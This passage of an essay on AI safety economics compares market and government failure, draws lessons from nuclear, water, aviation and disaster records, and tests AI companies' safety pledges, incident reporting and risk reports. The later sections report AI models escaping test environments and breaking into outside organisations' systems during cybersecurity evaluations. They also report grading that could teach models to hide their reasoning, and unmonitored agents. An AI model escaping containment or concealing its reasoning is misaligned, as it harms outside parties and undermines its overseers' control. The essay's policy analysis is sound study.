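A company can become less careful when safety-minded staff leave. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, which removes its best critics. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, resigned and publicly warned that safety had become less important than new products. He then joined Anthropic. His move strengthened safety research at Anthropic and weakened it at OpenAI, so its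 overall effect depends on which company builds the more dangerous systems.

### Investors who own everything else

An investor with shares in the whole economy would bear more of the loss from a catastrophe than the AI company does. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of every listed company in the world, including the AI company. Its share of the $20 billion gain is $200 million. If a fifth of the $100 trillion loss fell on listed companies, the fund's share of the expected loss would also be $200 million. If more than a fifth fell on them, the fund would want the company to wait, even if it cared only about its own pensioners.

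Such a fund would also have reason to oppose races between companies. When one AI company takes $240 billion from another, as in the earlier table, an investor who owns equal shares of both gains nothing. Competition lawyers worry about the same incentive, because common owners may also prefer companies not to compete on price.

In practice, widely diversified investors have little say over frontier AI. They can't outvote Anthropic's founders, and some of the company's largest shareholders have other reasons to want it to grow quickly. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in November and that Broadcom bought about $1 billion. Both supply Anthropic with computing power or equipment, so they earn more when it builds more. Fund managers also receive only a small fee on the money they manage, so they have little reason to study an AI company's safety tests.

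### Does restraint also pay?

Winter and Bullock acknowledge in *Radical Optionality* that companies have good reason to avoid accidents that would damage their reputations or provoke regulation, but they doubt that this is enough for the largest risks. Reputation restrains a company best when people can trace the harm to it and it is still in business to lose customers. Officials can also punish restraint, as when Anthropic lost government business for refusing Pentagon terms.

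Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is probably the best-known case of a company holding back a model. In April 2026 it decided not to offer the model to the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations so they could repair their software first. It also offered up to $100 million in free usage, though no law required it to take any of these steps.

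About nine weeks later, Anthropic launched a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biological requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from considering all existing safeguards inadequate to releasing a model to the public.

A rough estimate suggests that Anthropic could afford to delay the public release by nine weeks. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion. If an immediate release had raised revenue by a tenth, the delay would have cost about $800 million, or 4% of the $20 billion in the example.

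Anthropic also gained from waiting. It introduced its most capable model to some of the world's largest technology companies, received enormous publicity, and avoided blame for a possible wave of cyberattacks. Fable 5 then cost twice as much as the company's previous flagship model, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Some of the partners were investors or suppliers whose own systems were at risk, so the danger was much closer to Anthropic's business than a catastrophe that falls mainly on strangers. The decision is good evidence that a company will accept a short delay to prevent a visible harm, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would give up $20 billion to prevent an invisible one.

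Moonshot, a Chinese company, faced a harder problem because it publishes its models' weights, the files that let anyone run and modify them, and can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material related to cyberattacks from two stages of training, then compared the model with a version trained without this filtering. The test was to turn recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux into working attacks (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released one on 81%.

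The released model is still good at hacking, and far better than its predecessor, which scored 33.3%. But Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so the filtering kept Moonshot from giving attackers a model better than DeepSeek's. However, attackers who could already download DeepSeek's model lost little, and they may be able to restore some of the missing skill by training Moonshot's model further.

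Moonshot seems to have given up little, too. Most customers want a model to write software rather than break into it, and K3.1 Pro still scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The company also had political reasons to be careful. Its previous model had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment, the White House had accused it of using banned chips, and a week before the release China had proposed restricting exports of AI hacking tools.

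## Which has handled other catastrophic hazards better?

Frontier AI companies have a track record of only a few years, so a longer comparison of private and public care has to draw on older hazards. At power plants, waterworks and reactors, companies under a strong regulator have done about as well as public operators, and often slightly better. Several of the worst disasters happened where no outsider could or would stop the organisation in charge, whether it was a company or a government.

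### Public and private operators of the same thing

Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private operators under two American environmental laws. For the Clean Air Act, they used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. Of these utilities, 89% were public. They adjusted for each facility's size and earlier violations, and for state, year and local population.

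| Outcome | Public operators compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Any breach of the clean air law in a year | About 9% more likely |
| Serious or persistent breach of the clean air law | About 20% more likely |
| Health violations of the drinking water law | 14% more |
| Monitoring and reporting violations of the drinking water law | 29% more |
| Fine after a clean air violation | About 20% less likely |
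| Formal action after a drinking water violation | 3% less likely (not statistically significant) |

The gaps are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke the clean air law in a typical year, and public ownership raised that share by about one percentage point. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included every type of facility with federally reportable emissions.

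One explanation for public operators' worse record is that they find it harder to raise money for compliance. A company can usually pass the cost on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise taxes or water bills. Penalties are also harder to use against public agencies, because the people the regulator is protecting end up paying the fines, and no regulator can threaten to put the US Navy out of business. Public agencies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, lost in court when it tried to build a dam in breach of environmental law, then won an exemption from Congress. A state AI laboratory might do the same if an inspector ordered it to stop. But public operators may also look worse because they serve places that companies don't want to serve.

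Other research on drinking water complicates the result. *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (2020) used more than two million violation records and found that public systems more often exceeded contamination limits or failed to treat water properly, while private systems more often failed to test it or report the results. In Virginia, *Approximating Community Water System Service Areas* found monitoring violations 90% more likely in private systems and no significant difference in health violations. Skipping a test is cheaper than replacing a treatment plant, and many private systems never submitted their missed samples. Some of their apparent advantage may therefore come from contamination that went undetected because they didn't test for it.

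Sorensen Montoya (2024), in *Privatization and Quality*, followed municipal water systems in four states after companies bought them, and compared them with similar systems that stayed public. The sales led to about 1.4 fewer violations, a large effect given a sample average of 1.17. An index of regulated contaminants fell by 20%, and one of contaminants that pose an immediate danger fell by 30%. These indexes are better evidence than a count of violations, although they still depend on which samples companies choose to take. The buyers were monopolies whose regulators let them earn a return on what they invested, so new equipment could raise their profits. AI companies have no such guarantee for money they spend on safety.

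### Reactors after deregulation

From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's roughly 100 commercial reactors to companies that competed in wholesale electricity markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same years at those that were not (a difference-in-differences method).

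Safety improved after the sales. The reactors had fewer malfunctions that forced unplanned power changes, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Such events are rare, so the estimates are noisy. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) summarises work by Davis and Wolfram, which found that output at the sold reactors also rose by about 10% relative to the others.

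The new owners had a financial reason to be careful. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour earns about $960,000 a day, so a month's shutdown after a safety incident would cost its owner about $29 million in revenue. A utility with regulated prices might have recovered much of that from its customers.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in data and method and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was statistically insignificant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. The safer conclusion is that competition did not make the reactors measurably more dangerous.

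Most of the sellers were private companies, so the sales are better evidence about competition than about state ownership. They are a counterexample to the idea that competition always erodes safety, but electricity has little of the winner-takes-most reward that drives the AI race models, since a power company gains no lasting lead by restarting a reactor a week early. Benson also found that similar reforms brought large gains in reliability in the United States and Canada but modest ones or none elsewhere, so ownership and competition explain only part of how well a plant runs.

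In a summary of the research, Hausman (2014) warns that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, and that the result depends on having a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. All these studies compare operators that already answer to a regulator, so none is evidence for leaving companies unregulated.

### Five disasters

Studying individual disasters can't establish which kind of operator has more of them, because it leaves out the plants where nothing happened. It can still help identify the incentives that failed.

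| Disaster | Who had the final say | Incentive that failed | Theory that would have foretold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, from 1944 | US government | The agency responsible for safety also had to deliver plutonium | Government failure |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Soviet military | Officials had more to fear from disclosure than from deaths | Government failure |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary | Neighbours suffered harm for which the company paid little | Market failure |
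| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | BP | Managers could see the savings from speed but not the added risk | Market failure, in part |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) | The company could not pay for the worst case, and its regulator belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power | Both |

The US government built Hanford, in Washington State, to make plutonium for nuclear weapons. From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission both set the site's production targets and judged its safety. In December 1949 staff deliberately released radioactive iodine over nearby farms and towns in a secret military experiment, which residents learned about only in 1986. Officials believe that more than a third of the site's 177 underground tanks of radioactive waste have leaked, and the cleanup will probably cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Wolf's theory of agencies fits this well, because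 plutonium output is much easier to measure than safety. Voters couldn't correct the balance between production and safety because they didn't know about it.

Secrecy was even more complete after the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk. According to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, workers removed a clogged air filter and the next shift started production without a replacement. The KGB then confiscated hospital records, and for 13 years the government blamed contaminated meat. A private laboratory could make the same mistake with a filter, but few companies could have hidden the cause from doctors and courts for so long.

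At Bhopal, in India, water got into a tank of toxic gas at a pesticide plant that was losing money. The refrigeration unit meant to cool the tank and the flare meant to burn escaping gas were both off. Thousands of people died, most of them poor neighbours who were neither customers nor shareholders. Union Carbide, which blamed sabotage, could have paid far more than it did. The Indian government took over the victims' claims, demanded $3.3 billion and settled in 1989 for $470 million, or less than $1,000 for each of the more than 500,000 people who later qualified for compensation. The theory of market failure predicts the plant's neglect of safety, but the government was partly responsible for the low settlement.

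Deepwater Horizon fits the theory less well. BP was about six weeks behind schedule on an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, and each day on the rig cost it about $1 million. The explosion killed 11 workers and eventually cost the company about $65 billion. Given that loss, a shortcut that saved $1 million was a bad bet for BP if it raised the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 65,000. The project's managers felt the pressure of the schedule but would not bear the $65 billion loss themselves. Companies therefore have internalities too, and a large potential loss for shareholders doesn't guarantee that employees will be careful. The federal agency that oversaw drilling safety also collected the government's oil revenue, a conflict of interest of the kind public choice theory describes.

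TEPCO, a private company, ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant with defences designed for tsunamis of less than 6 metres. In 2008 its own engineers calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres. Executives asked for more research instead of building a higher wall, and a wave of about 14 metres struck in March 2011. Japanese law did not cap TEPCO's liability, but the damage was several times what the company was worth, so the government had to rescue it. The regulator was part of the industry ministry, and some of the ministry's officials retired to jobs at power companies. A commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded that the industry had captured its regulators.

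The Onagawa nuclear plant weakens any explanation of the Fukushima accident based on ownership alone. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and also belonged to a private company, Tohoku Electric, under the same regulator, but it shut down safely. Its builders had put it nearly 15 metres above the sea because an engineer insisted on that height.

### When the state caps the bill

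American reactor owners, unlike TEPCO, have a legal limit on what they would owe after an accident. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Owners now buy $500 million of private insurance for each plant. If an accident does more damage than that, every owner contributes up to $165.9 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total at about $16.3 billion, beyond which the industry owes nothing.

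If an accident did $200 billion of damage, roughly the scale of Fukushima, the fund would cover about 8% of it. The reactor's owner would lose the plant but pay only $166 million of its own money towards the damage, or less than 0.1% of the total. Victims would depend on Congress for the rest.

The cap deepens the judgment-proof problem, because even an owner with $20 billion in assets can ignore most of the harm. Olson's theory of small, well-organised groups explains how such a law passes. Legal Planet's *Risk, Subsidies, and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) notes that opponents of nuclear power and libertarians both object to the cap. Bradley (2026), in *Nuclear Power*, makes the free-market case that the cap weakened the discipline of lawsuits and insurance, so the regulator had to set safety standards instead. Congress wrote the original law to last ten years, but the authority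 to indemnify now runs to the end of 2065, according to the American Nuclear Society.

The law has some advantages. After a serious release of radiation, victims don't have to prove negligence, and one federal court handles all the claims. The shared fund also gives each reactor owner a financial interest in the safety of the others. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, partly because another accident anywhere could have ruined them all.

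The government gives similar protection to the contractors at its own nuclear sites, including Hanford. The Department of Energy (2023) says that the protection supports safety and that no adequate alternative exists. The department has an interest in that conclusion because it needs those contractors to do its work.

### Why aviation works

Commercial aviation is probably the best example of a mixed system that works. MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague estimated that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight worldwide fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

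Private American manufacturers need the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve their aircraft designs, and the FAA can also ground aircraft already in service. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It can't make rules, so it has none of its own to defend. Pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Airlines also have strong commercial reasons for care, because passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe, and pilots have a personal reason, because they are on board.

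The system still fails when these roles are not kept separate. Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to match a new Airbus, and the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification. Faulty flight-control software contributed to a crash that killed 189 people in October 2018. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, and a second crash killed 157 more people five months later. China was the first to ground the aircraft, and the FAA did so two days later.

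The FAA both runs air traffic control and oversees its safety. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had already come too close there more than 15,000 times in just over three years. The government had these warnings in its own data but had not acted on them.

### What carries over to AI

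A country with five frontier AI companies could station inspectors in all of them, as the NRC does at nuclear plants. But having so few companies would make it harder to learn from experience. If each reactor or AI company had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year, the world's 440 or so reactors would have about four accidents in a decade, enough to notice a problem, while the expected number for five AI companies would be 0.05. Mutual insurance would also raise less money. On Price-Anderson's terms, counting each company as one reactor, five companies would contribute only about $830 million in total after an accident.

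AI changes much faster than reactors or aircraft. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors with longer licence reviews later had fewer reportable safety events, which suggests that slow scrutiny can be worthwhile. But a reactor may run for 60 years after its review, while a frontier model may be obsolete before such a long review is finished. TEPCO had nearly three years to act on its tsunami estimate, and AI companies would release several generations of models in that time.

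Older industries also have far more data on small failures. According to *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, French nuclear operators report about 12,000 events a year, of which 600 to 800 count as significant for safety, though few appear in the international database. However, Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of French reactors made operators report more faithfully without making them more careful. A rise in reported AI incidents could similarly mean better reporting, worse safety or both.

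Early nuclear regulators had almost no accidents to learn from, and AI regulators are now in the same position with the largest risks. *Book Review*, an essay on the history of nuclear safety, describes how the nuclear regulators imagined the worst accident that could realistically happen and asked designers to prove that the reactor would contain it. AI regulators could copy this method, but engineers understand how a pipe breaks much better than anyone understands how an advanced AI system might evade control. Without that understanding, the worst case they plan for could leave out the real danger, as it did at Fukushima.

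Most of the reforms in these industries came after people died. The United States split up its offshore drilling agency after Deepwater Horizon, Japan created a more independent nuclear regulator after Fukushima, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX after a second crash. An AI catastrophe might leave nobody to make reforms, so a government would have to separate AI promotion from safety oversight in advance.

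The government would also have to keep regulating AI separate from promoting it. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Fifty years later, a new law directed its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to help nuclear technology spread as well as keep it safe, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. The courts have since affirmed that a president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

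## Have AI companies behaved as the market-failure view predicts?

Since 2023, AI companies have made written safety promises, faced stronger competition and had their first serious incidents, which is enough to test some of the market-failure view's predictions.

### Rules for a fair test

The prediction that companies will do too little about safety is too vague to test, because a critic can always say they should have done more. A test should look for conduct that costs a company money, since both careful and careless companies will make promises that cost them nothing. An event that market failure and government failure both explain shouldn't count as evidence for either.

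How much an event counts depends on how surprising it would be if the view were wrong. By Bayes' rule,

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the event if the view is right / probability if it is wrong)

Suppose a company has a 90% chance of weakening a promise if the market-failure view is right, but only a 30% chance if conscience and reputation are enough to restrain it. If the company does weaken the promise, the odds in favour of the market-failure view triple, so someone who was 50% confident in it should now be 75% confident. If the chance were 90% in both cases, the weakened promise would give them no reason to change their confidence.

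| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Companies weaken safety pledges when the pledges start to bind | A company holds back a valuable model for months because a pledge requires it |
| Safety effort falls as competition rises | Companies put a growing share of their resources into safety while rivals catch up |
| Companies underreport harm | A company promptly reveals a serious failure that outsiders could not have discovered |
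| Companies favour rules that bind their rivals too | A company opposes common rules, or asks for strict rules that apply only to itself |

Much of the evidence concerns Anthropic, which has made more promises than most of its rivals and published more about its own mistakes. Its record may therefore look worse than that of a company that has promised and disclosed less.

### From a promise to pause to version 3.0

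Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy matched levels of capability with levels of protection. For example, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model was about to become good enough to help someone make biological weapons and the matching safeguards weren't ready.

The promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, explains that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press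 the US government to regulate.

Some employees made the policy sound stricter than that. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs the LessWrong forum, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

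The policy did lead Anthropic to activate its third level of safeguards in May 2025, including software that blocks dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic took this precaution before it knew whether its models had crossed the threshold. This is evidence against the first prediction, although Anthropic (2026) says it could provide these safeguards at a reasonable cost.

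On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Even a long laboratory trial on biological risks gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- The higher levels called for protections that one company could not provide alone. A RAND report had called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

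Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against theft by state hackers, for instance, has moved from the first category to the second. Anthropic justifies this with the collective-action argument from the race models. It says that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead, and it would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models.

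Williams and Freund first disliked the change but came to think it better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to pause. But they still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse.

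They also point out that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals didn't match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters because if two companies each promise to be as strict as the other, neither has a reason to change, whether both start out strict or lax. The old starting point would have helped less in practice, since some rivals were lax from the beginning. Anthropic does promise to try to match a rival's better safeguards if the cost is similar, but some company still has to adopt them first.

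Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to be honest about its plans but broke promises that people relied on. Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable and thinks Anthropic should never have published it. Ruben Bloom, another critic, recalls Anthropic employees reassuring him that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, a position it also abandoned. Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic, replied that the company had misjudged how much policy and coordination to expect, and that the new commitments still give outsiders more information they can check.

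Anthropic's behavior fits the first prediction. It kept the safeguards its business could sustain and withdrew its promise to pause before that promise could do the business much harm. It did make a sacrifice by delaying a public version of Mythos, but the delay was short and no pledge required it. Anthropic may care about outsiders as much as it ever did. Competition can make restraint seem pointless even to a public-spirited company, which is also a market failure.

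### Other companies' promises

OpenAI had already revised its safety framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause is weaker evidence for the market-failure view than an actual reduction in safeguards would be, but it shows that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its promises.

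AI companies made their broadest set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, agreed to publish safety frameworks, and the original sixteen had to publish theirs before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. All the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.

Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with a framework in March 2026, so at least eight of the 20 Seoul signatories did not have one. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft in time for Paris, promised a final version within three months, and took about six. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, about three weeks before it published the model's safety documentation.

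Writing a framework or a safety document costs very little compared with building a frontier model, so competition is a weak explanation for these delays. More likely, the companies were late because nobody could punish them for it. Keeping the promise not to deploy could cost far more, and Anthropic's version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with that promise, because the company now leaves open that it might go ahead when the risk to the world is too high.

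### Has safety effort fallen?

The second prediction is the hardest to test, because the leading companies don't publish what share of their staff, money and computing power they devote to safety. In absolute terms, they do more safety work than they did in 2023. Anthropic and some of its rivals now run software that blocks dangerous biological requests, a safeguard early chatbots didn't have.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange about this between Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Amodei listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including its strict biological filters and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list included computing deals worth $500 billion and heavy internal spending on faster AI research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and predated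 his September call for the industry to slow down. Both lists can be accurate, because a growing company can spend more on safety and on speed at the same time.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI has rushed its testing. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had sometimes given testers only days to examine new models, while one tester of the earlier GPT-4 had six months. Automation could explain part of the difference, but testers complained that the process had become less thorough.

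The most important question is whether safety work keeps up with the models. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI, had unusually good access to Anthropic for an assessment it published in November 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved thought Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) compares this pace with the previous year's.

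If a company's capabilities advance twice as fast and its safety work grows by 50%, it does 25% less safety work per unit of capability progress. The 50% figure is invented, however, and AI may also speed up safety research.

Outside ratings are inconclusive. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies got some form of D, and none of the eight got higher than a D for its plans to keep superhuman AI under control. The three leaders' better grades suggest that companies trying to catch up take less care, as some race models predict. But the leaders also have more money for safety research, and the ratings depend partly on what companies choose to publish.

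### Who reported the incidents?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act.

The Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, but lawyers disagree about what that covers. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests that OpenAI may have done more than the law required by filing a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report this incident but that the rule might not cover future ones. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by its consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property.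 If an AI agent escapes but does little harm, the incident may therefore not count, although regulators could learn a lot from it.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that the Commission confirmed OpenAI had sent no formal report about another incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, so the company was not hiding it from the regulator. It is unclear whether the incident was serious enough to require a report.

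Anthropic had incidents too. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, which the company had missed when it searched about 141,000 test transcripts. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

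The market-failure view predicts this kind of delay, because a company gains little from looking hard for harm it has done to strangers. It doesn't predict that the company will publish what it finds. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected, although silence is risky because victims can sometimes trace an attack themselves. The company also played down the problem at first, telling Congress in a letter that the faulty setup was to blame and that the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked back the letter.

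Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents to the EU AI Office, which found them insufficient and asked for more.

### What Anthropic's risk reports reveal

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. The second report, published in August 2026, was 186 pages long. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also admitted to an 11-month gap in the software that blocks dangerous chemical and biological requests.

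Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists further lapses that Anthropic disclosed in the report. The company had let AI agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring, and had accidentally let its grading process affect models' written reasoning, which could teach them to hide what they were thinking. These disclosures are the best evidence against the third prediction, since outsiders would probably never have learned of the lapses otherwise. They weren't prompt, though, because Anthropic itself had overlooked the gap in its blocking software for 11 months.

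In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

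To its credit, Anthropic did not use its power to veto the review or remove parts of it, and let METR publish a conclusion that undermines the company's main evidence for safety. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not discover problems that the company had missed or left out.

The November assessment was more thorough but gave the public less evidence to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. This may be a good reason, but it means competition can keep safety evidence secret even when a company has nothing embarrassing to hide.

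The public and private versions of the August report also differed in a way that favoured Anthropic. Brinsa reports that the public version said AI had sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

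Other companies have let outsiders in too. In early 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot that assessed the danger from AI agents inside the companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees'. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no powers that Anthropic can't withdraw. That is a strong objection to treating METR as a regulator but a weaker one to using it as a source of information, since it has published several findings that Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid.

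### Rules that bind rivals too

The race models suggest that companies may sincerely want common rules. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Quartz (2026) reports that in July 2026 he also backed mandatory safety testing for all capable AI systems, including those that people can download. This requirement would bind both Anthropic and the open-model companies that compete with it.

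Other companies don't fit the prediction as well. OpenAI's president, for example, helped fund Leading the Future's campaign for light regulation. A company that expects to win the race, or that doesn't think the risk is large, may prefer no rules.

When companies do ask for common rules, rent-seeking explains it as well as market failure does. The details of a rule can help tell the two explanations apart. A company that wanted to keep out start-ups would not want to exempt them, yet Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that Amodei defended California's law partly because it spares smaller firms. But this is weak evidence against rent-seeking, because start-ups that small are hardly a threat to Anthropic.

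The draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress in 2026 looks more like rent-seeking. Mowshowitz says the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways, but would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than nothing. Calvin complained that the draft would also have made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. Williams and Freund had already noted that a company blaming a collective action problem should campaign harder for strong regulation.

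The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, went much further the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale in November. It organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI despite warning about it, quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

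One signatory was Oliver Hart, an economist behind the model of public and private ownership. Others have competing interests, such as a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company. The signatures show that people with very different views of AI distrust Anthropic, but they add no evidence about its conduct. "Quietly" is also an unfair description of version 3.0, which Anthropic announced and explained at length, though it fits the earlier widening of the exception better. The charge of racing is harder to answer. Anthropic argues that it can influence the industry only from the front.

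### The score

| Prediction | Score | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges weaken when they bind | Largely right | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and cited competition, though it kept its existing safeguards |
| Safety effort falls as competition rises | Unproven | Safeguards have grown, but so has the speed of development, and companies don't publish the share they spend on safety |
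| Companies underreport harm | Half right | Companies disclosed damaging incidents and lapses, but found some of them late and withheld important evidence |
| Companies favour rules that bind rivals too | Right for Anthropic, less so for OpenAI; counts for neither theory | Both the wish to escape a race and the wish to hamper rivals would lead a company to support such rules |

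## Have governments behaved as public choice theory predicts?

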